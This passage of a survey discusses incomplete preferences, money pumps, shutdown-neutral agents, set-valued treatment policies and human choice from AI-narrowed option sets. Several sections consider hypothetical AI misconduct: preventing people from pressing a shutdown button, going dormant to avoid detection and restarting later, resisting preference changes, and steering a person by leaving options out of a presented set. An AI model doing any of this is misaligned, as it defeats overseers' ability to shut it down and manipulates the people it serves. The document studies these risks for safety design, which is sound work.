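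Petersen adds a second condition for choices over time and calls the resulting rule *Dynamic Strong Maximality* (DSM). If several plans are acceptable now, the agent must pick one that wasn't worse than another plan available earlier. In the overpayment pump, an agent with the apartment can acceptably keep it or switch to the $210 room. But ending with the $210 room was worse than keeping the $200 room, which was an option earlier, so the agent keeps the apartment. The second condition only chooses among acceptable plans, so it never makes the agent act against a preference.

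He then proves results for agents that plan in different ways:

| How the agent plans | What the theorem covers | What the agent avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Uses strong maximality for each choice separately | Choices without chance events | Forced losses |
| Makes a new plan with DSM at each step | Choices without chance events, or with chances that don't depend on its later plans | Forced losses, permitted losses and missed gains |
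| Predicts its later choices and uses DSM | Choices with or without chance events, even if the chances depend on its plans | Forced losses, permitted losses and missed gains |

The last row includes cases where someone predicts what the agent will do later and acts on the prediction. Petersen proves that an agent that predicts its own choices can still miss gains if it follows Bradley's rule without the extra condition.

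These theorems answer the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must end up with dominated strategies. Petersen thinks Wentworth and Lorell reached that conclusion because they tacitly assumed a different way of choosing. Discussing Petersen's results, Wentworth said he normally takes "no preference" to mean that the agent won't trade either option for the other. An agent that applies this rule to one trade at a time misses the saving on the hotel room.

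Wentworth also suggested that counterexamples with only a few choices might fail in a larger world with more opportunities to trade. Petersen replies that his theorems don't limit the number of choices or options. There is a separate dispute about whether an agent that follows DSM ends up acting as if it had completed its preferences.

The theorems also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout and that it has exact probabilities for chance events. The agent must know the *decision tree*, which shows every choice it could face and what could follow from each, or at least have beliefs that cover all the possibilities. The tree can be large but must be finite.

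Planning over such a tree can take a lot of computation. Designers often use dynamic programming, which solves the last choices first and reuses those solutions to solve the earlier ones. This works when the best choice at any point depends only on what can still happen, a condition called separability. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, notes that agents that give up separability can no longer rely on dynamic programming. Under DSM, for example, the right choice between the apartment and the $210 room depends on whether the agent could once have had the room for $200. Jaffray proposes methods that treat the decision maker at different times as cooperating selves. These methods avoid dominated strategies and remain practical to compute.

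A real agent will also face options it never considered. Petersen discusses a version of the missed-saving pump in which the agent doesn't know that the apartment leads to the $200 room. It may then keep the $210 room and learn too late that it could have had the $200 one. He attributes this mistake to ignorance rather than incomplete preferences, because an agent exactly indifferent between the apartment and the $210 room could make it too. By contrast, an agent that didn't foresee the second offer in the overpayment pump could still avoid the loss by remembering the $200 room it gave up.

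## Whether agents would complete their preferences anyway

An agent that plans ahead with a suitable rule can avoid the money pumps while keeping its preferences incomplete, but it might complete them anyway. Its earlier choices could narrow its later ones, it could commit in advance to a fuller ranking, or training and competition could favour agents that rank all their options.

### How earlier choices narrow later ones

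In the overpayment pump, the booking agent can swap its $200 room for an apartment and then swap the apartment for the same room at $210. It doesn't rank the apartment against the room at either price. Of the three possible courses, Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down rules out making both swaps, because the agent would end up paying $10 more for the room it gave up.

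| First choice | Second choice | Result | Does the policy permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the $200 room | None | $200 room | Yes |
| Take the apartment | Keep the apartment | Apartment | Yes |
| Take the apartment | Take the $210 room | $210 room | No |

If someone offered this agent only the apartment and the $210 room, it could choose either. Once it has given up the $200 room, it always keeps the apartment over the $210 room. Anyone who saw only that second choice would think it preferred the apartment. This is *trammelling*, and the worry is that after enough choices the agent would behave as if it had a complete ranking.

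*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that this can't happen if the agent knows the whole decision tree from the start. The $210 room was never part of an acceptable plan, because the $200 room was available and better, so the first swap didn't rule out any acceptable option. The agent also didn't reveal a preference for the apartment over the $200 room, since it might keep the room if it faced the same sequence again. Petersen offers this as a conceptual argument rather than a theorem.

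His theorems cover agents that don't know the whole tree. Such an agent may think it has reached the end of a sequence and then discover another choice. If the discovery brings no new options, the agent may still choose any option it first found acceptable. New options can restrict its choice, however, because Petersen extends his rule so that an agent never takes something worse than an option it knew it could have had. Suppose the agent takes the apartment, believes the matter is settled, and then learns that it could have the room for $210. It must keep the apartment, although it had never considered the $210 room when it made its plan.

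Petersen also proves a limit on this narrowing. Suppose the options are sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. However the tree grows, the choice stays open among the best options in each class, so there are always at least as many open options as classes.

The limit is fairly weak. For the agent that discovers up to five facts, short trajectories form one class and long ones the other. Of the agent's 36 unranked pairs, the theorem guarantees an open choice only between five facts in a short trajectory and five in a long one. After turning down five facts in a short trajectory, for example, the agent could no longer choose four facts in a short trajectory over any number in a long one.

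The theorem also assumes that the tree contains no chance events and that the options fall into separate classes. The second assumption would fail for the booking agent if someone offered it a free penthouse that it preferred to both the room and the apartment. An agent that satisfies POST fits this assumption better, because it never ranks trajectories of different lengths, however good one of them is.

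### Does it matter which plans were permissible?

In the discussion of Petersen's results, Wentworth objected that safety depends on what an agent actually does, not on which plans were permissible beforehand. As he understands the rule, an agent picks one permissible plan at the outset and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the first step. If one permissible plan leads to the shutdown button being pressed and another leads to it staying unpressed, the agent might pick either plan and then stop people from changing the outcome.

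Another participant described an agent that lets itself go inactive to avoid detection, after arranging to restart later in better conditions. If the agent refuses this plan because it can't compare the inactive state with its present one, it gives up a sure gain. If it agrees, it accepts shutdown in exchange for a better result later, much as an agent with complete preferences would.

Petersen replied that permissibility matters because it shows what the agent doesn't mind. If early and late shutdown are both permissible, the agent has no reason to give up anything to make either more likely. He agreed that this is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said Thornley's proposal adds conditions to keep the agent from interfering with the shutdown button. He had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both his rule and those conditions.

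Wentworth is right that the agent's behavior is what matters. His objection is strong against anyone who relies on open choices alone, but Thornley doesn't. Trammelling fills in missing preferences without reversing existing ones, and a neutral agent already prefers leaving the button alone to giving something up to interfere with it. The danger would be a new preference for late shutdown over early shutdown. Trammelling could produce one only if the agent faced a direct choice between shutdown times, and Thornley thinks capable agents never do.

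The amount of trammelling depends on the environment and on the agent's memory. For trammelling to occur, the agent has to remember what it gave up and keep encountering worse versions of those things. An agent with no memory would avoid trammelling, but a broker could get it to overpay.

### A committee with a contract

*Why Not Subagents* describes a more deliberate route to complete preferences. Wentworth had argued that a committee of utility maximizers could lack complete preferences as a group without being exploitable. Nate Soares persuaded him that the members would gain by agreeing in advance on how to trade off their interests. If so, an agent whose preferences work like a committee's has a reason to commit to more complete preferences.

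In the post's example, David and John share a pizza. They will get three offers to swap it for one with a different topping, and they accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. Anchovy is David's second favorite topping, after sausage, and John's second least favorite, ahead of only cheese. As a pair, they therefore don't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

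If they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings they don't have, there are 64 equally likely sequences of offers.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Final pizza in 64 sequences, with vetoes | Average with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
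| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 |

Under the contract, John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy. A single lottery before the first offer gives a two-thirds chance that David must also give up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these changes leave anchovy as likely as before, so the only overall effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. Each man's average utility rises from about 3.23 to 3.28.

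Without the lottery, the contract would favor John. If both men always gave up their vetoes, they would end up with anchovy in only seven sequences, and John would gain seven times as much as David. In other examples David would lose outright, which is why Wentworth and Lorell add the lottery.

The contract in effect completes the preferences by maximizing a weighted sum in which David's utility counts twice as much as John's. With that weighting, mushroom scores 4, anchovy and pepperoni tie at 7, and sausage scores 12.

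Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Some lottery over new preferences leaves the third option as likely as before and moves probability from the worse of the other two to the better. They conclude that preferences with this pattern are unstable, and that anyone who wants to use them to keep agents safe must find a way around the argument.

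### The reply about the veto rule

Thornley replies that the gain depends on this particular veto rule. David and John judge each offer only against the pizza they have. They would refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy even if they knew that someone would offer them pepperoni next. An agent that compared complete plans would take the anchovy to get the pepperoni, without needing a contract.

An agent that can't look ahead never learns that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no motive to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their committee is short-sighted when it trades and far-sighted when it signs the contract. They think this can still be realistic if a designer or training process sets a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. But a designer with that much control could give the agent foresight instead.

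Wentworth answered that an agent may look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley would have the agent assign probabilities to later offers. Suppose the pair has mushroom and thinks there is a 75% chance that taking anchovy will lead to pepperoni. Both then prefer to take the anchovy, because it raises David's expected utility from 1 to 2.25 and John's from 2 to 2.5. If the chance is only 25%, John's expected utility from taking the anchovy is 1.5, below the 2 he gets from mushroom. The pair then has no preference, and keeping the mushroom is not a mistake by its own standards.

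This reply works against the claim that the agent needs a contract, but it doesn't fully answer Wentworth's earlier worry. At the start of the game with random offers, an agent that compared whole policies would reject the vetoes because the contract is better for both members. It would choose a policy that no other policy, or lottery over policies, could improve on for both members. Any such policy maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Within that game, the agent would therefore act as if its preferences were complete, although they didn't determine the weights and it might use different weights in the next game.

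Even for a short-sighted agent, completing the preferences helps only if some sequences of offers are more likely than others. Suppose a booking agent must choose between a hotel room and an apartment. In half of all cases, taking the apartment would lead to an offer of the same room for less. In the other half, taking the room would lead to an offer of the same apartment for less. If the agent takes the room with probability p, its chance of missing a saving is

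0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

If the two cases are equally likely, committing the agent to always take the room, or always the apartment, doesn't change its chance of making the mistake. If the cases split 60 to 40, committing it to the apartment lowers that chance to 40%. An agent that knew which offers were coming could avoid the mistake altogether.

The contract also requires the members to share beliefs about the offers and to be able to commit to the contract. If David and John disagree about which toppings people will offer, there may be no lottery that both find attractive, though they could then make bets with each other. If they learn more as they go, they need to agree on a policy that responds to new information rather than a fixed ranking. Petersen questions the committee model itself, arguing that an agent with a single incomplete set of preferences is not the same as a group of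 agents that negotiate.

### Would an agent protect its gaps?

An agent usually has a reason to resist changes to its preferences. If it prefers X to Y and someone reverses this, it will later choose Y, which is worse by its present standards. But an agent with no preference between X and Y lacks this reason to resist coming to prefer X, because it would then choose X, which it has no objection to now. Thornley accepts that this is a serious limitation, because an agent may have no motive to preserve the gaps in its preferences that its designers rely on.

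The limitation is less serious when the new preference would affect other choices. An agent that came to prefer late shutdown would start to spend money on delaying shutdown. A neutral agent regards that money as wasted, so it has a reason not to acquire the preference. It has no such reason to avoid completing its preferences in a way that never leads it to spend money on changing when it is shut down. Developers could also train an agent to value keeping its present pattern of preferences, but that training would have to hold up when the agent can modify itself.

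### Does competition remove agents that others can exploit?

Developers and markets could also complete an agent's preferences without any decision by the agent. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, and they keep the versions that perform best. This process should tend to remove agents that lose money through badly structured preferences.

A money pump can harm an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the right offers in the right order. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI agent usually has easier methods, such as giving it false information or using better knowledge of the market it trades in, and these work just as well on an agent with complete preferences.

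Removing every such weakness also takes effort that developers could spend on making the agent better at finance, which might save it more money. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world can take more computation than any system has, so a capable agent can at best approximate them. Companies survive in competitive markets despite similar flaws. A board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even when each director's own ranking is consistent.

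Competition probably pushes AI agents towards expected utility maximization mainly in situations that they meet often and where other parties try to exploit them. The agents don't need foresight, because developers and markets select which systems survive, but losses from exploitation must be frequent and large enough to affect that selection. Even then, selection against exploitable agents need not eliminate incomplete preferences, because an agent with such preferences can avoid the losses by planning.

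Knowing that an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility is also not enough to predict what it will do. One needs to know what it values, because with no limits on the utility function, any behaviour can count as maximizing. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. These trades fit a utility function that values a banana most at one moment, a carrot most at the next and an apple most after that, even though they look like a money pump.

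### When selection favours a mixture

Selection can even remove agents that always take the same action. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study an agent that must sometimes choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. Many copies of the agent face the same choice in each generation, and the environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce, so an agent that always takes the same action dies out when the environment rewards the other one.

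Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, at random. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, after five generations on average. If a share f of the copies chooses the task and each successful copy produces m new ones, the population's long-run growth rate is

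log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f).

The population's long-run growth rate is highest when f, the share of copies sent to the task, is 0.8. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, but the population survives whichever action the environment rewards. Populations with other mixtures also survive but grow more slowly. After 100 generations, a population that sent 90% of its copies to the task would typically be about 1% as large as one that sent 80%.

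The result depends heavily on the shared risk. If each copy served a different user, and the users' judgments were independent, a population that always chose the task would grow fastest. If the reward is common to all copies in half of the generations and separate for each copy in the rest, the best share for the task is about 88%. The result also depends on the penalty. In the 80/20 example, always choosing the task becomes the best policy once copies that break the rule keep at least a fifth of the offspring they would otherwise have had.

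The selection environment also matters. Brennan and colleagues prove that in a test environment that rewards only task completion, the population that always chooses the task grows fastest. Developers who selected agents in such an environment would therefore favour a policy that fails where conduct also matters.

None of this requires foresight or incomplete preferences. The copies can follow a lottery without any plan, and selection favours one exact mixture of actions over every other, so the model gives no advantage to leaving the choice open. Under a permissive rule, selection can therefore preserve variety in the copies' actions while putting strong pressure on how the copies choose among the permitted actions.

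Whether training produces a mixture depends on what the training rewards. In experiments with small neural networks, Brennan and colleagues found that networks came close to the best mixture when they were trained to predict which action the environment would reward and were given their full history to learn from. Networks that learned by reinforcement from the rewards for their own actions moved towards taking the same action every time in a given situation.

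## Algorithms that return a set of actions for a person to choose from

Reinforcement learning usually produces an agent that takes one action in each situation. Designers can instead build an agent that rules out bad actions and lets its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, choose among the rest. The principal's judgment then serves as the selection rule.

### Policies that allow several actions

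Much of this work comes from medicine. Milani Fard and Pineau observe in *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies* that doctors are slow to accept software that prescribes one treatment and leaves little room for their input. The paper proposes a *set-valued policy*, which returns a set of allowed actions in each situation instead of one action. It makes no assumption about which allowed action the doctor will take.

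Their setting is a Markov decision process. At each step a system is in some state, somebody takes an action, and the action brings a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. A reward that comes one step later counts for a fraction g as much, where g is called the discount factor. Because the doctor's picks are unknown, Milani Fard and Pineau value a policy as if she always took the worst allowed action:

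V(s) = the minimum, over allowed actions a, of [reward for a + g × expected V(next state)].

A policy is acceptable if, in every state s, its value V(s) is at least (1 − ε) times the best value achievable from that state, where ε is the tolerance.

In their example, someone makes three choices in a row. At each of the first two, action A leaves the total unchanged and action B lowers it by 3. At the third, A adds 100 and B adds 99. The best possible total is 100, and the tolerance is 5%.

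| Steps at which B is allowed | Worst total | Within 5% of the best? |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 99 | Yes |
| First and third | 96 | Yes |
| Second and third | 96 | Yes |
| All three | 93 | No |

A policy that allows B at the first step cannot also allow it at the second without breaking the limit. The two largest policies each allow B at only one step, so a designer or a search procedure has to decide at which step the doctor can choose it.

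Milani Fard and Pineau also applied the method to data from a depression trial with more than 4,000 patients and 19 treatments. For the second stage of treatment, a policy with no tolerance gave one treatment for each of four levels of severity. With a tolerance of 2%, it gave two to four treatments for each level. They suggest that a doctor use a small tolerance when she wants to rely on the software and a larger one when she trusts her own assessment more.

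### Small losses add up

If an algorithm checks each action separately and allows any that loses at most d compared with the best action, the person may lose up to d again at every later step. This check is simpler, but it assumes that every later choice is the best one.

Let L be the largest total loss that allowed picks can cause from any state. The first pick loses at most d. Everything after it loses at most L, discounted by g. So L ≤ d + gL, which gives

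L ≤ d / (1 − g).

With d = 0.1 and g = 0.95, the total loss can reach 2, which is twenty times the loss from one pick. With g = 0.99, it can reach 10.

Suppose the best action always gives a reward of 1 and the worst allowed action always gives 0.9. With g = 0.95, taking the best action every time gives a total of 20. Taking the worst allowed action once lowers this by 0.1, or half a percent, but taking it every time lowers the total to 18, a loss of 10%.

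A designer could shrink d. To keep the total loss below 0.1 in this example, each pick could lose at most 0.005. That limit is safe but stricter than necessary, because it assumes that every later state will offer an action that loses as much. Methods that work out the worst sequence of allowed picks can permit more actions, since they count only losses that could actually occur.

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a way to learn such policies from experience, without a model of how actions change the state. The algorithm needs an estimate of the best achievable value in each state, which ordinary reinforcement learning can supply. After each step, it does the following:

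1. It lists the actions in the new state whose estimated value is within the tolerance of the best.
2. It updates the value of the previous action as if the person will take the worst action on that list.
3. If the list is empty, it assumes the best available action instead.

An action stays in the set only if it would be acceptable even if every later choice were the worst one allowed. In a test on a simple grid, Tang and colleagues found that checking each action separately broke the overall limit at tolerances below 4% and produced sets that were only slightly larger.

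The algorithm provably works when no state can recur and no reward is negative. Otherwise, allowing an action can lower a state's value so much that the action no longer qualifies. Removing it raises the value and makes the action qualify again, so the set may never settle. Recording the number of visits as part of the state prevents such loops but makes the problem larger.

Tang and colleagues then used records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The actions were 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the only reward was for survival. With a 5% tolerance, half the states had more than one allowed action. Healthier patients had more options on average than sicker ones.

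Some sets listed very high doses of both as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest these patients were so ill that the outcome was similar either way. The two courses differ greatly in other respects, such as side effects, which a doctor can take into account. But the algorithm may instead have learned little about such patients, and a doctor who sees only the set cannot tell which explanation is right.

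### Permissive controllers

Engineers use formal verification to prove that a system meets a requirement, for example that its brakes fail with a probability of at most one in a million. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) construct permissive controllers, which allow several actions in a state and still meet the requirement. The proof has to cover every allowed choice of action and everything the environment might do.

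In one example, a robot must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average, while a second robot sometimes gets in its way. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes 5. The controller can therefore allow either direction for the first move, provided that it requires east after south and south after east.

The slower route takes 1.5 more moves but is still acceptable, because the standard is a fixed requirement rather than closeness to the best possible result. The spare options are useful if an action becomes unavailable or somebody adds a restriction later. Designers can also set a penalty for forbidding each action, and the algorithm looks for the controller with the lowest total penalty. This lets designers protect the options that matter most to users.

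### When the model may be wrong

A guarantee about a person's worst choices still depends on the model used to calculate it. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) extends permissive controllers to systems whose transition probabilities are known only within ranges. Song and Marrero also allow rewards to be uncertain in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026). They require the loss to stay within a limit under every plausible model, whichever allowed actions people choose, even if they choose differently each time they face the same state.

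Song and Marrero compare the worst picks with the best policy under the same model. Suppose a person can choose action A or B, and two models are plausible. Under the first, A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 9.5. Under the second, A gives 4 and B gives 4.2. Choosing the wrong action never reduces the reward by more than 0.5. But subtracting the lowest possible reward from the highest across both models gives 6, and a designer who relied on that figure would forbid a harmless choice.

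Song and Marrero prove that finding a model under which a policy breaks its limit is NP-hard, even if the policy allows only one action per state. No known algorithm can therefore check the guarantee exactly and quickly in every case, so they calculate an upper bound on the loss instead. Starting from a policy whose bound is within the limit, they add one action at a time and keep it only if the bound stays within the limit.

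Song and Marrero tested this on treatment plans for high blood pressure, with ten yearly decisions and uncertain forecasts of each patient's blood pressure and cholesterol. The limit on loss was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about eleven days in full health. The survey data represented 32.0 million American adults with more than one suitable treatment, and the method could guarantee a choice of treatments for 93.6% of them. When Song and Marrero built the sets from the central forecast alone, only 0.2% of the plans met the limit under all the forecasts. Among the plans that failed, the median worst loss was 0.30 quality-adjusted life-years, ten times the limit.

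The choices also seem worth having. Always picking the treatment that required the fewest medication changes reduced the expected number of changes over ten years from 4.0 to about 2.4. The average loss was less than one day in full health, compared with picking the treatment with the best predicted outcome.

These are predictions from a model, not results from patients, and the main analysis kept the drugs' effects fixed. For 3.4% of the adults, no plan could meet the limit under every forecast, even with a single treatment at each step. The best plans used few drugs under low-risk forecasts and many under high-risk ones. In synthetic tests where each reward and probability could vary independently, none of the methods certified a policy for an uncertain model with eight or more states. Wide uncertainty can therefore leave no option that is safe under every model.

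### Scoring a set by how people are likely to pick

Planning for the worst pick may be too pessimistic when the chooser is an expert. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, May 2026) scores a set by the average outcome under an assumed way of choosing. The chooser might pick at random, take the lowest dose, or follow the pattern of past prescriptions.

Suppose treatment A succeeds in 80% of cases, B in 78% and C in 50%, and doctors have so far chosen A 60% of the time, B 35% and C 5%.

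| Set | Success with the worst pick | With random picks | With past habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 78% | 79% | 79.3% |
| A, B and C | 50% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

Adding C looks disastrous if we assume doctors make the worst pick, and almost harmless if we assume they keep to their habits. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that if experts choose better than chance, the true score is at least as high as the score for random picks. They also acknowledge that the real pattern of choices depends on how experts respond to the sets. A doctor who rarely used C might use it more often after seeing it on a recommended list, so past habits may not predict the list's effect well, and experiments are needed to measure how people perform with such sets.

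One of their methods keeps a treatment if the upper end of its confidence interval is at least as high as the best lower end among all the treatments. This is interval dominance applied to statistical estimates, so a treatment can stay on the list because little is known about it. Tang and colleagues' sets are supposed to contain actions with similar outcomes, so a long list suggests that the choice hardly matters for survival. A long list of treatments that the data cannot rule out may contain large differences that nobody has measured, so people need to know which kind of list they have.

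### Would the agent hand over the choice?

These algorithms assume that the agent presents its set and waits for the person to choose. Benavoli and colleagues use a model called the assistance game to ask when an agent would want to do so. In the model, a robot has found an action that might improve on the status quo. It can take the action at once, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either approves the action or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it must learn from her choices.

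Suppose the robot estimates that the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her, and the status quo is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If she never makes mistakes, deferring is worth 5, because she will approve the action if it is worth 10 and stop it if it is worth −6. If she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 5 − 8e, so the robot should defer as long as she decides wrongly less than 37.5% of the time.

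If the robot is certain that the action is worth 2, it learns nothing new by deferring, and any chance of a mistake makes deferring worse than acting. Benavoli and colleagues prove the general results.

| | The person never errs | The person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is uncertain of her utilities | Deferring is always optimal | It depends on the robot's uncertainty and her errors |
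| The robot is certain of them | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |

If asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of a person's utilities won't defer, even to a person who never makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that learned a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

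A careful person can look unreliable when she chooses between options she can't compare. Suppose one job scores 8 for pay and 2 for interest, and another scores 3 for pay and 6 for interest. If she has to pick one and gives pay a weight of w and interest a weight of 1 − w, she picks the first job when w is above 4/9. Because she has no settled view of how pay and interest compare, her weight may vary around that level, and her choice will vary with it.

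When a person judges options by two conflicting standards, a robot that assumes her preferences are complete will treat the effects of that conflict as error. The same problem arises with raters who have to pick between incomparable answers. Benavoli and colleagues show that the apparent error grows as the two standards conflict more. If the robot is also certain of her utilities, it will stop deferring to her. Forcing people to rank everything can therefore weaken the robot's reason to consult them about difficult trade-offs.

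If the person is allowed to answer that neither option is better, and she makes no mistakes, deferring to her is never dominated. But the robot doesn't have to defer, because acting at once isn't dominated either when the proposed action is better for pay and worse for interest. Benavoli and colleagues have the robot take no action when it cannot compare its options, but designers have to add that selection rule. The analysis also assumes that the robot's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. A robot with a different goal, such as making paperclips, would not have these reasons to defer.

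### Leaving hard choices to people

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, welcomes machines that would help people decide on careers and marriage, and help governments decide on taxes and even wars. But she thinks some choices should remain with people. In a hard choice, neither option is better and they are not equally good, but they can still be compared. Chang calls such options "on a par". In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she proposes teaching AI models to recognise hard choices and present them to people. She thinks this is necessary for alignment because a machine that ranks options that are on a par distorts their value, though she expects it to be expensive.

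Chang's reason for involving people differs from the one in the assistance game, where the person has information that the robot lacks. A robot that learned enough in that game would no longer need to ask. In an essay for the New Statesman, Chang argues that people create their commitments by choosing, for example by accepting years of drudgery to get a big house and garden. If so, observing past behaviour cannot fully reveal a commitment that someone has yet to make, and better predictions would not remove the need to ask. That seems right for a choice of career, where the person has to live with the commitment, but much less so for a choice between two file formats.

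Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current agents could not carry out the first half of the proposal, because agents that optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. The two jobs illustrate part of the difficulty. With a fixed weight of 0.6 on pay, the first job scores 5.6 and the second 4.2, so an agent that adds up the scores ranks the first job clearly higher. Without adding them up, an agent would flag every conflict between objectives, including whether to spend a penny to save a life.

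Representing preferences by a set of utility functions is a compromise between these extremes, since the set can be limited to reasonable weightings. In a small simulation, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could select more than one option. This suggests that an agent could learn where a person's standards conflict if she were allowed to select more than one option. The simulation doesn't show that an agent could recognise hard choices in ordinary life, where nobody has listed the standards in advance.

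Wang also argues that keeping a person in the loop is not enough in many settings. An agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour can't stop for each difficult one. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project led by Chang to develop algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior military commanders face in war games and in the field. A war game leaves time to test whether the algorithm identifies the right choices as hard, but a commander in the field may not have time to consider them.

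### Whoever draws up the set can steer the choice

A person can choose only from the options she sees. Suppose a manager prefers renegotiating a cloud contract to moving to cheaper servers, and prefers either to deleting files. An agent whose objective favored moving to cheaper servers could offer her only that and deleting files. She would make the final choice, but the agent would have steered her to the cheaper servers by leaving out renegotiation.

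Benavoli and colleagues compare three strategies for choosing which action a robot proposes. The robot could look for the largest improvement, the largest improvement that the person will recognise as one, or the action she is most likely to accept. They call the last strategy "corporate". If she never errs and the robot knows what she wants, any improvement meets this strategy's goal, so the robot might offer her something worth 6 in place of something worth 5 when it could have offered something worth 20. Small improvements keep her coming back, and companies that charge for each use would profit from that.

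An algorithm can steer people without being designed to. When two sets of actions tie for largest, as in Milani Fard and Pineau's example, the search procedure may determine which one the doctor sees. Maximizing the number of allowed actions can also favour several similar doses of one drug over a single different treatment. Song and Marrero let designers give some actions more weight, which can correct this but gives the designers more influence. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique that cuts a permissive policy down to one action per state because the result fits into a smaller decision tree. This leaves only permitted actions but removes the person's choice.

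Guarantees that cover the worst picks limit the harm an agent can do by hiding actions. Removing actions from a safe set leaves it safe, as long as at least one remains in each state. In the blood pressure example, an agent that hid some of the allowed treatments could not push the expected loss above 0.03 life-years under any of the forecasts. But the limit applies only to what the model measures. A doctor chooses among nearly equivalent treatments because she cares about things the model leaves out, and the agent could steer her choice on those without breaking any guarantee.

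The simplest safeguard is to show the person choosing every option that passes the test, along with the current treatment. Song and Marrero's model starts with up to 196 drug combinations, however, and if too many pass, somebody has to shorten the list. A principal can check a shortening rule fixed in advance more easily than an agent's case-by-case decisions about what to leave out.

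## Experiments with people choosing from a restricted set

Leaving the final choice to a person helps only if people choose well from the sets they get. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), using a game about fighting a wildfire. The 1,600 people they recruited online played 16,000 games in total.

### The wildfire game

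The game takes place on a ten-by-ten map of a forest, where some tiles are already on fire. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the other fires may spread to neighbouring tiles. Each healthy tile shows one to nine trees. A tile with three trees has a 30% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour, and a tile with nine trees has a 90% chance. Fires burn out by themselves after three steps, and no tile burns twice. When the last fire is out, the player's score is the number of healthy tiles left.

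The AI is a neural network that learned from 150,000 practice games without people. It scores each burning tile by how well the game should go if the player puts that tile out and the AI makes all the later choices. The system rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 and then builds a set:

1. It always includes the tile with the highest score.
2. It draws a small random number and adds it to the score of every other tile.
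3. It includes each tile whose raised score is within a fixed tolerance of the highest score.

The other burning tiles look faded, and players can't select them. Players can choose any burning tile when the tolerance is 1, but they nearly always have to take the AI's first choice when it is 0.

Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.93, 0.89 and 0, and the tolerance is 0.1. The first two are always in the set, and the last almost never is. The third is included only if it gets a random boost of at least 0.01, which happens about 32% of the time with the study's settings.

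The random boost makes the chance of seeing each set change gradually with the tolerance, whereas without it a tiny change in the tolerance could suddenly add a tile to the set. The average result therefore changes gradually too, so a test at one tolerance gives information about nearby ones. Straitouri and colleagues use this in an algorithm that searches for the best tolerance. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals and tests the midpoint of each. It then drops any interval that does clearly worse than the best one, splits each remaining interval in half, and tests again with more games. On the recorded games, this search came closer to the best tolerance than testing evenly spaced tolerances with the same number of games.

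The system judges each tile separately, so unlike Tang and colleagues' method for treating sepsis, it doesn't limit the total loss from a series of poor picks. It relies instead on a tolerance that suits the way people play.

The best tolerance was about 0.1. At that tolerance, people choosing from the restricted sets earned an average reward 29.65% higher than people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the AI playing alone. Letting the AI play alone would therefore have achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement over people playing alone.

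The gain over the AI is statistically significant, but Straitouri and colleagues used the same games to pick the best tolerance and to measure its benefit, which tends to exaggerate small gains. Still, players beat the AI at several tolerances, so the gain is probably not just luck. The AI had the same map as the players, so they weren't adding information it lacked. They may have been good at choosing between tiles the AI scored almost equally.

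### Should people be free to overrule the set?

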